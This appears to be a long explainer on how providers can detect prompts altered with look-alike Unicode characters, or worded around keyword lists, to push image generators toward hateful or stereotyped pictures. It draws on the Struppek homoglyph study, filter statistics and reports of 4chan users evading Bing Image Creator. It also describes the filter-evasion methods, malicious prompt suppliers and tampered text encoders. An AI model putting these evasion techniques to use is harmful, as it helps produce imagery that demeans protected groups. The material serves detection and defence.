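# Detecting prompts altered to make image generators produce hateful pictures

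## How an image service reads and screens a prompt

An image generator is a program that draws a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The provider is the company that runs the generator and is responsible for its output. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's services alone produce 4 billion images a week. Providers forbid certain kinds of picture, including those that demean people for their race or religion, and use filters to enforce the ban.

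Some people try to get hateful pictures past an image service's filters with prompts that look harmless to both a reader and a word filter. They may replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet, or combine innocent words to describe a demeaning scene. To catch both, a provider needs to know the steps that turn a prompt into a picture, because evidence that is clear at one step can be gone by the next.

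### From characters to a picture

OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for software developers, includes a harmless request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The request reaches the service as a string of bits. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) describes how software turns bits into readable text. The software looks up each group of bits to find a code point, the number that identifies a character in the Unicode standard. The code point stands for an abstract character, such as the Latin capital letter A, and a font then supplies the glyph, the shape on the screen. UTF-8, the encoding that 98.3% of websites used in July 2024, represents each code point with one to four bytes.

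Software compares characters by their code points, the numbers Unicode assigns them, so it can treat letters that look identical to a reader as different. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, give the example of the capital A, which looks the same in the Latin, Greek and Cyrillic alphabets but has a different code point in each.

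| Character | Code point | Same number in decimal | Bytes in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin capital A | U+0041 | 65 | 41 |
| Greek capital A (alpha) | U+0391 | 913 | CE 91 |
| Cyrillic capital A | U+0410 | 1040 | D0 90 |

Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different code points. A plain search for "APPLE" in Latin letters will miss a copy that begins with the Cyrillic A, even if the two look identical. Some code points are invisible, such as the zero-width joiner, U+200D. It has a legitimate use, joining several emoji into one, so a provider cannot treat its presence alone as a sign of bad intent.

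Next, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with its own number. A common word such as "cat" usually makes one token, while a rare word is split into several. If someone replaces a letter of "cat" with a homoglyph, the text no longer matches the familiar word, and the tokenizer splits it into smaller pieces. Di Cristofaro shows a similar problem in programs that linguists use to count words. One short test sentence contained emoji and the word "love" in look-alike characters. A human reader would count eight words, but one program counted nine tokens and two others counted thirteen. Those programs split text differently from an image generator, but the problem arises for the same reason, which is that they work on code points the reader cannot see.

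The tokens then go to the text encoder, the part of the generator that turns the prompt into numbers that guide the picture. Its output is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. In 2022 the encoder often came from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, which OpenAI had trained together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. The training pulled the embedding of each picture toward that of its own caption. As a result, distance between embeddings works as a rough measure of difference in meaning. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two embeddings *a* and *b* is

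cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

that is, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5 and a dot product of 24, so their similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3) the dot product is zero, and so is the similarity.

Finally, the image model uses the embedding to draw the picture. A diffusion model, the common type in 2022, starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the embedding at each step to make the result fit the text. In OpenAI's DALL-E 2, another network first converted the text embedding into an image embedding. Because a homoglyph changes the tokens, it can also change the embedding and therefore the people or buildings in the picture.

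### How current generators differ

The CLIP encoder of 2022 was a separate component that converted one text into numbers. It could not refuse a request or take an earlier message into account. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator built into the language model that also handles the conversation. That model is autoregressive, meaning it produces its output piece by piece, whereas the DALL-E series uses diffusion (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's models before GPT Image 2 first produced a sequence of image tokens, 1,056 of them for a square picture of medium quality.

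OpenAI retired DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on May 12, 2026. Its newest generator, GPT-Image-2.6, has a setting for how much the model plans before rendering. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), an earlier version can also search the web and turn a basic prompt into a researched one. The words a person types may therefore be a small part of what determines the picture.

A Cyrillic A still reaches a current model as a different code point, but the older research can't establish whether it still alters the picture, so a provider has to test that on its own generator. The older results remain directly relevant to anyone who runs a generator from that period. Stable Diffusion, one of the two systems that Struppek and colleagues examined, is open source, and copies of the 2022 versions remain in use.

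### Where a provider can check

Many services rewrite a prompt before they draw it, so only the raw text is certain to keep the original code points. In OpenAI's example, the language model turned the cat-and-otter request into three sentences and added that both animals are "cute and friendly". It also put the scarf on the otter, although it was unclear in the original request which animal had it. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* documents a larger change in a service that used the now retired DALL-E 3. The six-word prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became an 86-word prompt that added a setting sun, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier.

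The rewritten prompt should be checked because the generator makes the picture from it. The original still needs its own check, because a language model that paraphrases it may replace a homoglyph with an ordinary Latin letter, removing the evidence of the alteration and possibly its effect. The model may also put the intended meaning into plainer words, which makes the rewritten prompt easier to judge than the original. Microsoft lists rewriting before the content filter in its processing order and returns the rewritten prompt with the picture. A provider that stores both versions can compare them later.

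The provider can also check the finished image before the user sees it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks before and after generation. A language model compares the request with the company's policy before the request goes to the generator. A second model then examines all text and images that enter the generator, and examines the output before release. When a check blocks a request, the service can tell the developer whether this happened at the input or output stage and give a broad category, such as harassment. OpenAI's *Image generation* notes that this message omits the internal labels and scores.

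A user may also develop a picture over several messages. In OpenAI's guide, the follow-up to the cat-and-otter request is "Now make it look realistic", which cannot be judged without the earlier messages that show what "it" refers to. Providers can review conversations both as they happen and afterwards. OpenAI does so for biological risks, using automated systems and human reviewers, and suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse. The system card does not describe an equivalent review for hate.

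### The kinds of filter

At each of these points the provider can choose among several techniques.

- A keyword list blocks a prompt that contains a listed word or phrase. It is cheap and its decisions are easy to explain, but a changed letter or a different choice of words defeats it.
- A trained text classifier is a model that has learned from labeled examples to score a text for forbidden content.
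- A comparison of embeddings measures how close a prompt lies to known hateful concepts, for instance by cosine similarity, and flags the prompt when the closeness passes a set threshold.
- An image classifier scores the picture itself, whatever the prompt was.
- A general vision-language model, which accepts both text and pictures, can act as judge. The provider gives it a written policy and asks whether the prompt, the picture or the two together violate it.

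Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *T2I-RiskyPrompt* that classifiers need many training examples and do poorly on harmful content unlike those examples. A vision-language model can apply a new rule without new training, but only if someone has written the rule carefully. OpenAI has moved in this direction. Classifiers run the check before generation in Images 2.0, according to its April 2026 system card, and a language model runs it in Images 2.5, according to the September card. Using several checks together is an older practice. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* listed refusals by the chat model and classifiers for prompts as separate measures.

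### Hateful and stereotyped images

A hateful image demeans people for belonging to a protected group. A stereotyped image portrays a group through fixed cultural features, such as dress or jewelry. Many pictures are both, but a poster for a folk festival may be stereotyped without being hateful, and a picture can insult a group without showing any of its traditional features.

Struppek and colleagues imagine a case between the two, in which a user asks for "an evil person" and receives only faces from one group in society. Each image might pass as an ordinary portrait. The offense is the link between the prompt and the group, which becomes clear only across many images, so a filter that examines one image without its prompt has little evidence of it.

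Hateful and stereotyped images call for different responses from a provider. It can block all hateful images, but blocking every stereotyped one would also turn away a teacher who wants a picture of national costumes. The distinction also matters when reading the research. An experiment may show that a foreign letter fills pictures with cultural stereotypes without showing how often the pictures are hateful. A filter can also do well in a broad safety test that doesn't cover hate. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues contains 6,432 prompts in 14 subcategories, ranging from pornography to copyright, but none of the subcategories is for hate.

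### Recall and false-positive rate

A detector's recall is the share of hateful items it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Suppose a service receives 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are hateful and 990 harmless. If the detector flags 9 of the hateful prompts and 99 of the harmless ones, its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 10%. Only 9 of the 108 flagged prompts, or one in twelve, are hateful. Because hateful requests are rare in ordinary use, even a low false-positive rate affects many people. If nearly all of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images are harmless, a rate of 1% would mean about 40 million wrongly flagged pictures a week.

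The system card for Images 2.0 reports how many violations the prompt and image checks caught, with all forbidden categories combined. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts it had designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged 685 to be violations. The prompt check caught 529 of these, a recall of 77.2%, and the image check caught 598, or 87.3%. The prompt check caught 60 that the image check missed, so together they caught 658, or 96.1%. If the two checks had failed independently, about 20 violations would have escaped both, but 27 did, which suggests that some cases are hard for both.

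The 27 missed images make up 3.9% of the violating images but 0.9% of all the images in the test. In the product's "thinking" mode, the two checks together caught a smaller share of the violating images, 87.5%. Even so, 99.2% of outcomes were safe, compared with 99.1% in the standard mode, because the thinking mode produced far fewer violating images to begin with.

OpenAI reports a separate result for hate in its card for Images 2.5. With the Sunburst model, 87.7% of the prompts in that category led to a safe picture, 11.9% led to an unsafe picture that the filters blocked, and 0.36% led to an unsafe picture that the filters would have let through. The filters therefore stopped about 97% of the unsafe pictures. The card gives no separate figure for prompts with altered characters, so a provider cannot judge from this result how well the same filters handle homoglyphs.

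None of these tests measures the false-positive rate in ordinary use, which usually rises with recall. OpenAI published rates for both kinds of error in its 2025 generator, based on thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards. With filters on prompts and outputs alone, 4.5% of the test cases ended in a forbidden picture, and the system refused 5.9% of the requests that the rules allowed. When OpenAI let the chat model refuse requests as well, forbidden pictures fell to 2.9% and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. Such testers send more borderline requests than other users do, so the rate of wrongful refusals in everyday use was probably lower.

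## Who can alter a prompt and what the provider can see

A provider's filters check the text it receives, which may differ from what the person typed. A writing tool, a collection of ready-made prompts or another company's app can change a prompt before it reaches the generator. If the provider blames the sender for every bad prompt, it will sometimes punish someone who never noticed the alteration, while whoever made it continues to supply altered text to others.

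The table sets out four cases. Hateful pictures harm the people they demean in every case, so the third column lists only who else may be harmed.

| Who makes the change | Who knows about it | Who else may suffer | What text the provider receives | Which records can show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user words or alters the prompt on purpose | The user | People who come across the picture later | The user's own text, with any altered characters intact | The account's earlier requests and refusals |
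| A prompt tool or database hands the user altered text | The supplier | The user, who may take the blame | The altered text, sent from the user's account | The supplier's copy, and matching text from unrelated accounts |
| A service rewrites the prompt before forwarding it | The service | The user and the provider | Only the rewritten text, unless the service sends both versions | The service's copies from before and after the rewriting |
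| A supplier tampers with the text encoder | The supplier | The provider and all its users | An ordinary prompt with nothing wrong in it | The encoder file's origin, and a comparison with a trusted copy |

### Users who alter prompts on purpose

In October 2023, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, made antisemitic pictures with Bing Image Creator, a free Microsoft service that had just switched to OpenAI's DALL-E 3. According to Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E*, they shared a guide with examples of memes its writers considered good and bad, and discussed ways around Microsoft's filters. The guide also spread on 8kun, a similar site. In an archive of 4chan's politics board, 254 posts since October 1 contained Image Creator's web address. This count is a rough measure of interest in the tool, since a post with the address might contain several pictures or none.

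Bellingcat found by experiment that Image Creator filtered at two points. The service refused some prompts immediately, apparently because they contained words from a fixed list, and stopped others after image generation had started. The word check blocked well-known terms but often accepted more obscure ones for the same subject. All the methods Bellingcat described depend on word choice rather than look-alike letters, so a search for unusual code points would not have detected them.

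A Microsoft spokesperson told Bellingcat that the company was adding guardrails and filters. OpenAI's spokesperson said that Microsoft applied its own safety measures to DALL-E 3. Microsoft ran the service, so it was the company that could match a prompt to an account. The tests are too old to show how well current filters would work. The guide still matters to anyone who reads a provider's records, because a user who works out a wording alone tends to leave a series of refusals before the prompt that succeeds, while a user who copies from a guide may send only the finished version.

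The nonprofit CyberWell monitors antisemitism online. Its *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) analyzes 307 posts that appeared on five social media platforms between January 2025 and February 2026. CyberWell used keywords and AI detection tools to find posts, which trained analysts then reviewed. The analysts applied the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism and two categories that CyberWell added, for denying attacks on Jews and for claiming that Jews staged them. To decide whether AI had made a post, they looked for platform labels, watermarks, visible signs of synthesis and captions in which the user said so. The sample is mostly in English.

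The posts drew more than 30 million views and 2.8 million likes, shares and comments. Instagram had 24.8% of the posts but 62.4% of the views. One Instagram account that published fake news segments had 5.5% of the posts and 18.6% of the views. The platforms differed widely in how much they took down. The shares for Meta and YouTube in the table were calculated by subtraction from the shares CyberWell gives.

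| Platform | Share of the 307 posts | Share of its posts that the platform removed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram (Meta) | 37.5% | 67% |
| TikTok | 35.8% | 88.2% |
| YouTube | 18.6% | 28.1% |
| X | 8.1% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 63.5% |

The overall removal rate is higher than the 52.5% that CyberWell found for antisemitic posts of all kinds in 2025, but the mix of platforms can explain the difference. X supplied 37% of the posts in the 2025 data. If it had supplied the same share here, and the removal rates for X and for the other platforms combined had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been about 50%. CyberWell is also a trusted flagger for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, so it reports posts to them directly. Posts that nobody reports may stay up more often.

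Platforms removed 87.3% of the posts that openly glorified or called for violence against Jews, although CyberWell infers from the high view counts that removal often came late. The posts that stayed up were mostly indirect, relying on jokes, coded language, familiar stereotypes about money or a label such as "satire". Pictures from benign-looking prompts are likely to be indirect too, so a provider shouldn't count on social media companies to catch what its own filters miss.

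CyberWell chose the 307 posts because they were hateful, so the sample shows what circulates but not how often people misuse image generators. Calculating that rate would require the number of hateful requests and the number of all requests. The sample leaves out pictures that people made and never posted. It also includes songs and videos, and a significant share of the posts are copies of one AI-generated song, so fewer than 307 items were generated separately. The study doesn't include the prompts, so a hateful video in it may come from an altered prompt, a plain request to a generator with weak filters, or a model that someone ran at home with no filter.

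Newer evidence about Instagram also doesn't show what people ask image generators to draw. *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes tests by the Nexus Project, a group that researches antisemitism. After less than an hour of watching antisemitic videos on a new account, the group saw almost nothing else in its feed. It also judged much of the antisemitic content on Instagram to be AI-generated. Harrison Dupré got similar results with a decoy account. Meta replied that the report contained factual errors and that the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms had not changed since 2025. The tests measured what Instagram recommends to one account, whereas prevalence concerns the platform as a whole.

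### Tools and databases that hand over altered text

A person who wants a better picture may use a tool that suggests prompts, or copy one from an online database. Struppek and colleagues argue that a malicious supplier could replace a Latin letter in a minor word, such as an article or a preposition, with a homoglyph, or add an extra character. The user sees nothing wrong and sends the prompt, but the generator processes a different code point. In the 2022 systems, this was enough to produce pictures with cultural stereotypes. A supplier could thus make a neutral description of a job produce pictures of a single ethnic group. The user might attribute the result to the generator's own bias, which would damage the provider's reputation.

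The argument is plausible because copying and pasting normally preserves code points. It also requires that the generator respond to the homoglyph and that no program along the way replace it with the ordinary letter, and the supplier controls neither condition. Struppek and colleagues tested altered prompts on generators but did not examine any prompt tools or databases. They present the malicious supplier as a possibility.

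A single request tells the provider little about whether a user was deceived or acted deliberately, because the text and the kind of account are the same in both cases. Struppek and colleagues also point out a harmless explanation, which is that some users may add a character from their own script to get pictures closer to their own culture. A foreign letter therefore shows that a prompt mixes scripts, but the provider needs other evidence to determine why.

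If hundreds of unrelated accounts send a prompt with the same homoglyph in the same position, they probably got it from a common source. To tell whether the users knew about the alteration, the provider has to find that source and see how it presents the text. Users were probably deceived if the source is a database entry that describes an ordinary landscape and doesn't explain the Cyrillic letter in it. They probably acted deliberately if it is a post that explains the trick, like the guide on 4chan.

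A provider can also supply the prompt database itself. OpenAI lists templates and shared prompts among the new features of ChatGPT Images 2.5, so one person can send text that another wrote. Unlike with an outside database, the provider can record who created a shared prompt and what text it contained at that time.

### Services that rewrite prompts

Image generators commonly rewrite prompts without showing the user. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024 and read the prompts it wrote for itself. A request for "a group of rich people" became one for "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people" in front of a mansion. Slightly fewer than half of the 20 pictures from this request showed a range of skin tones. When they asked for just "rich people", the rewritten prompt did not mention diversity, and a user had no way of knowing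 that leaving out "a group of" made a difference.

The rewriting can also remove much of what the person wrote. Kayser-Bril's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* describes an experiment with 8,700 pictures of candidates in the 2024 European election. DALL-E 3 turned a German prompt about a named politician into an English one about "a blonde female politician", dropping the name and adding a hair color. It expanded a seven-word prompt about another candidate's dinner with staff into a paragraph that assigned an ethnicity to each guest. Programmers could read the new text through the API, which software uses to send requests to the service, but people using the regular interface could not.

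Microsoft says it rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3 to improve safety and produce more diverse, better pictures, and customers could not turn the rewriting off. It also says the same prompt could be rewritten in different ways. Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter* describes a similar feature for Imagen models, which is on by default but which customers can disable. In its example, one request for two pictures of a raccoon in formal clothes produced two rewritten prompts, one with a tuxedo and one with "a dapper suit". To keep a complete record, an app must therefore store the rewritten prompt with each picture. This is impossible for Imagen prompts of 30 words or more, because Google Cloud returns the rewritten text only for shorter ones.

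In all these examples, the company that ran or hosted the generator rewrote the prompt, so it could keep both versions. A separate app can also rewrite a prompt with any language model before sending it to the provider. The provider then receives a fluent, detailed prompt and has no sign that the user wrote something shorter. If the provider rewrites the prompt again, the version it records as the original has already been edited. The provider would have to ask the app's operator to find out whether the user typed an innocent request.

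A stereotyped picture doesn't prove that anyone rewrote the prompt with bad intent. Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times, and every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man in business dress. The rewritten prompt they print as typical mentions a tailored suit and a modern office, so the rewriting explains part of the stereotype. But none of the 20 rewritten prompts mentioned ethnicity, gender or age, so the image model added those itself. The researchers could separate the two causes only because they had the rewritten text.

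In some newer generators there is another hidden text to consider. A language model reads the user's prompt together with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, write this step as

*e* = *f*(*u*; *s*),

where *u* is the user's prompt, *s* the system prompt, *f* the model that processes the text and *e* the embedding that guides the picture. A change in *s* can alter the picture even if *u* stays exactly the same.

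To measure the effect, Park and colleagues gave 1,024 prompts to eight generators and made ten pictures from each prompt. The prompts ranged from two words, such as "A botanist", to long descriptions. Four of the generators used a language model to process the text. When a prompt left features such as age or ethnicity open, these four produced pictures that were further from an even mix of people than those from the other four. The two groups of generators differ in other ways, so this comparison can't establish the cause. A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed only the system prompt. Without the system prompt, the embeddings of neutral job titles had weaker associations with gender. The team also converted embeddings back into words, and in 64% of cases the words matched the demographic features of the person in the picture.

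The experiments measured demographic skew, and a skewed set of pictures is not necessarily hateful. The results still give a provider a reason to record which version of the system prompt each request used. If pictures of one group change for all users on the same day, an edit to the system prompt is a more likely cause than a sudden change in what users want.

Struppek and colleagues, Baum and Villasenor, Kayser-Bril, and Park and colleagues report no confirmed case of a tool or service that rewrote prompts to make pictures hateful. None of them set out to look for one, and victims could easily miss the rewriting, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Still, a provider choosing where to begin has better evidence of deliberate users than of hostile intermediaries.

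### Tampered text encoders

Someone who alters the text encoder can change the picture without changing the prompt. Struppek and colleagues warn that generators built on ready-made encoders are highly susceptible to such hidden changes. The risk mainly concerns companies that assemble a generator from parts, for instance by downloading an encoder someone else trained. Generators without a separate encoder carry a related risk if the company gets the whole model from an outside source.

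Prompt records can't reveal a tampered encoder, because every prompt in them is genuine. The provider needs records about the encoder itself, such as where the file came from, who has modified it and when the service began using it. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, can confirm that the file matches the one the supplier published, but it offers no protection if the supplier published a tampered file. The provider can also run harmless prompts through the encoder and a trusted copy, and compare the embeddings. This test can miss a change that affects only a few unusual prompts, so the provider still needs to check the finished pictures.

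### Tracing a change to its source

An investigator can find where a text changed by comparing copies from different points along its route. The change happened after the last copy that lacks it and before the first copy that has it. Suppose a provider receives the prompt "a red barn at dawn" through an app, and the first letter is the Cyrillic а (U+0430) instead of the expected Latin a (U+0061). An investigator could narrow down the source with three copies of that character.

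| In the text the user entered | In the text the app sent | In the text the provider received | Where the change happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| U+0430 | U+0430 | U+0430 | Before the app: the user, or a source the user copied |
| U+0061 | U+0430 | U+0430 | Inside the app |
| U+0061 | U+0061 | U+0430 | Between the app and the provider |

The comparison works only if all three copies preserve the exact code points. The provider controls only the last copy, so it needs a way to match its records with the app's. OpenAI advises developers to log the request ID when a request fails, and the same ID can link the two sets of records when a request succeeds.

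Another useful record is a code for each end user. OpenAI asks apps to include such a code, the safety identifier, with every image request in a conversation, including later edits. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends creating it by hashing the username or email address, which produces a string that doesn't reveal the original. For visitors without an account, the app can send a session number. If an app has 500 active users and all the altered prompts come from one identifier, the likely source is that user or something the user copied. If they come from 480 of the 500, the most likely source is the app itself.

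However, OpenAI only recommends identifiers, and a dishonest operator could invent some because the app assigns them. Requests may also come from a thief who has obtained the app's API key, the secret code that identifies the app to the provider. OpenAI tells developers to revoke a stolen key promptly. A provider should check whether the requests came from the operator's own systems before holding the operator responsible.

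When the provider doesn't trust an intermediary's records, it can test the service directly. It opens an ordinary account there, sends harmless prompts and compares what it typed with what arrives. The test set should include many descriptions of people in different wordings, since Baum and Villasenor found an addition that appeared with one phrase and disappeared without it. The number of prompts matters too. If a service alters a share *q* of prompts at random, the chance that *n* test prompts all arrive unaltered is

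(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a service alters 5% of prompts, 59 tests give a 95% chance of catching at least one alteration. A service that recognizes test accounts, or that alters only prompts on certain subjects, could go undetected in a much larger test.

Sometimes an investigation begins with a picture on social media, as in CyberWell's study, and the provider has to work back to the prompt. OpenAI marks pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5 in two ways. It stores information about the picture's origin with the file, in a standard format called C2PA, and it embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind, in the image itself. The marks can show that a picture came from OpenAI's generator, but the company would still have to find the matching request in its records to learn the prompt and which account sent it.

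## How one foreign character changes the picture

In 2022, Struppek and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for "A city in bright sunshine" and got cities in various architectural styles. They then replaced the first letter with the Greek capital alpha (U+0391), which looks the same on screen. The new pictures showed cities with traditional Greek architecture. Two of the four resembled Athens, with Mount Lycabettus clearly visible.

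The altered word was an article, which adds almost no meaning to the prompt. The prompt doesn't mention Greece, so a reader would see nothing unusual and a keyword list wouldn't flag it. Struppek and colleagues describe their study as the first to examine how image generators respond to prompts with non-Latin characters. The study tested generators from 2022 and measured cultural change, not hatefulness, so a provider needs to know its details before relying on it.

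### Examples from DALL-E 2

The team tried similar substitutions with other prompts and scripts between August and December 2022. DALL-E 2 returned four pictures for each request, and the study always shows all four. The team therefore didn't pick the most striking picture from each set, although they could still have chosen prompts that worked well.

The prompt "A photo of a flag" tended to produce American flags. With a Greek A it produced Greek flags, and with a Cyrillic A it produced the flags of many European countries. With the Scandinavian letter Å, a prompt for a sunny city produced a waterside city like Trondheim or Bergen. In portraits, a single Korean, Arabic or Indian character in a minor word changed faces, clothing and jewelry.

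A careful reader might notice the ring on the Å, but the generator responded to it in much the same way as to the Greek A. Even an emoji could change a portrait. Any foreign character might have an effect, though one that closely resembles a Latin letter is harder to notice.

A foreign character in a minor word can add a culture to the picture, but one in an object's name can remove the object. When the team replaced the B of "Ben" in "Big Ben in the rain" with a Cyrillic letter, DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without the clock tower. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured this kind of loss in Stable Diffusion, but not cultural change. On a set of image captions, look-alike characters reduced the match between picture and prompt faster than typing errors or sound-alike spellings did.

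### The controlled experiment

Examples can't show how large or consistent an effect is. The effect was also hard to measure in DALL-E 2, because users could not set the seed, the number that determines the random noise from which a picture starts. Two requests with the same prompt could therefore give very different results. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, the team could use the same seed with and without the foreign character, so any difference between the two pictures came from the character.

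Struppek and colleagues wrote three sets of ten short prompts, one about people, one about buildings, and one about miscellaneous subjects such as food, clothing and religion. Each prompt contained a mark, as in "A small # town", which they deleted for the Latin version and replaced with one non-Latin character for the altered version. They used five characters that resemble the letter o, from Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic, Korean and African writing. They made ten pictures from each version of each prompt, which gave 100 pairs of pictures for each character in each set.

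The controlled experiment added the foreign character on its own, where an adjective might go, whereas in the city example a Greek letter replaced a Latin one and the prompt looked normal. A reader would probably notice a stray "o", so the measurements describe a more visible kind of alteration than the letter replacement that makes homoglyphs hard to detect.

Struppek and colleagues also chose many of the prompts' subjects because local culture usually shapes them. "Traditional # food" and "A photo of the # national flag" are almost incomplete without the name of a country, so a faint hint could decide the result. A foreign character has less to influence in a prompt for a bowl of apples. Choosing culturally specific subjects makes sense for finding an effect, but it may overstate the effect's size in everyday prompts.

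### Relative Bias

To score the pictures, the team used OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP with different training data from the encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Using the generator's own encoder as the judge could have built its associations into the measurement. For each prompt they wrote a caption that named the expected culture, such as "A small Greek town", and calculated the cosine similarity between that caption and each picture. Their measure, Relative Bias, is the average percentage by which the foreign character raises this similarity:

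Relative Bias = (1/*N*) Σ [*S*(*x̃ᵢ*, *zᵢ*) − *S*(*xᵢ*, *zᵢ*)] / *S*(*xᵢ*, *zᵢ*)

Here *zᵢ* is the caption that names the culture, *xᵢ* is the picture from the Latin prompt, *x̃ᵢ* is the picture from the prompt with the foreign character, *S* is the cosine similarity, and *N* is the number of comparisons.

Suppose two comparisons give these invented scores. For the small town, the similarity to "A small Greek town" rises from 0.20 to 0.26, or 30%. For the sunny city, the similarity rises from 0.25 to 0.275, or 10%. The Relative Bias is the average of the two increases, 20%. This doesn't mean that one picture in five looks Greek. The average would also be 20% if one similarity rose by 40% and the other didn't change.

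Of the five characters, the Greek one mainly affected buildings, probably because ancient Greek architecture is so well known. The Korean and African characters affected people strongly and the other subjects clearly. The Arabic character affected all three sets, and the Cyrillic one had a smaller but noticeable effect. The measure may understate the Cyrillic effect because it compares each picture with one expected culture. Pictures that move toward several countries at once, as the flags did, would gain less similarity to any one.

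The experiment compares prompts that contain a foreign character with prompts that don't. Testing a stray Latin letter as well would have shown how much of the change comes from disturbing the prompt in any way. Disturbance alone probably doesn't explain the whole result, because a Greek letter mostly affects buildings, while a Korean one mostly affects people.

### Why the text encoder reacts to one letter

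Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to the text encoder. They computed CLIP embeddings for single characters from several scripts and plotted them in two dimensions. Characters from the same script clustered together, which shows that the encoder distinguishes scripts but doesn't establish that it connects them with cultures.

To find evidence of that connection, the researchers changed the prompt's embedding but not its text. They subtracted the embedding of the Latin o from that of a foreign character and added the difference to the embedding of "A man sitting at a table". The pictures took on features of the culture that uses the foreign script, although every letter of the prompt was Latin. The difference between the two characters therefore contained cultural information that the image model could use.

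The team also ran a statistical check called the Word Embedding Association Test. It uses two sets of characters, for instance *A* for Latin and *B* for Greek, and two sets of seven words, *X* with terms such as "Western" and "Berlin" and *Y* with terms such as "Hellenic" and "Athens". For each word *w*, the test calculates how much closer its embedding is to the Latin characters than to the Greek ones:

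*s*(*w*) = mean similarity of *w* to *A* − mean similarity of *w* to *B*.

If "Athens" has an average similarity of 0.60 to the Latin characters and 0.70 to the Greek ones (invented figures), its score is −0.10. The effect size *d* then compares the two sets of words:

*d* = (mean of *s* over *X* − mean of *s* over *Y*) / standard deviation of *s* over all the words.

A large positive *d* means Western words lie closer to Latin characters and Greek words closer to Greek ones. With word sets of equal size, *d* cannot exceed 2. The table shows results for the CLIP encoder in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and for a multilingual version of CLIP trained on data in a hundred languages.

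| Script | Effect size, CLIP | *p*-value, CLIP | Effect size, multilingual CLIP | *p*-value, multilingual CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.4213 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.8103 |
| Arabic | 1.81 | 0.0003 | −0.24 | 0.6707 |
| Korean | 1.61 | 0.0006 | −0.23 | 0.6649 |
| African | 1.07 | 0.0210 | 0.40 | 0.2416 |

The *p*-value is the share of all possible ways of dividing the words into two sets that give an association at least as strong as the real division. Fourteen words can form two sets of seven in 3,432 ways, so the lowest possible value is 0.0003. Greek, Cyrillic and Arabic all had this value, so no other division of the words gave a stronger association with their characters.

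The African result may be weaker because that set had only five characters, against ten for each of the others, and some of those five also belong to other writing systems. The letter ọ (U+1ECD), for example, is used in Vietnamese as well as in African languages. It made DALL-E 2's pictures look Vietnamese and Stable Diffusion's look African. A provider therefore can't rely on one list matching characters to cultures for every generator.

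The multilingual encoder showed no significant association for any script. The difference probably comes from the training data. In a collection of mostly English captions, a Greek letter is rare and tends to appear with a picture of something Greek. In a multilingual collection, Greek captions also describe everyday things such as cats and cars, so the letter is less closely tied to Greek subjects. However, a nonsignificant result doesn't prove there is no association, and this test examined only embeddings, not pictures generated with that encoder.

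### What weakens the effect

The thirty prompts were kept short because the generators of 2022 often misunderstood complex ones. Struppek and colleagues report that the effect of a foreign character can weaken or disappear as a prompt gets longer. Strong explicit details, such as a celebrity's name or a hair color that conflicts with the expected appearance, can also suppress it. Using several foreign characters can partly restore the effect, but it also gives a detector more characters to find.

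These limits matter for services that rewrite prompts. Even if a homoglyph remained after a prompt was rewritten as thoroughly as Microsoft's Seattle prompt, many explicit details would also influence the image. The experiment more closely resembles a service that sends short prompts unchanged to an older generator.

A foreign character sometimes changed only the colors or surroundings, in a way the team could not assign to a particular culture. Relative Bias can miss such changes because they may not bring the picture any closer to the caption.

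### Generators since 2022

Struppek and colleagues repeated the measurement on three other systems. Stable Diffusion 1.4 behaved much like version 1.5. DALL-E 2 also showed the effect, but its scores varied much more because the team could not fix the random seed. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the effect was weaker overall and almost vanished for the Cyrillic and African characters, but it seemed stronger than before for the Korean character. Updating a generator can therefore reduce the effect for one script and increase it for another.

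The figures for version 2.1 need some caution because the model used to score the pictures was less independent of the generator than in the earlier measurement. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, list the generator's text encoder as OpenCLIP ViT-H, the same type of model that Struppek and colleagues used for scoring.

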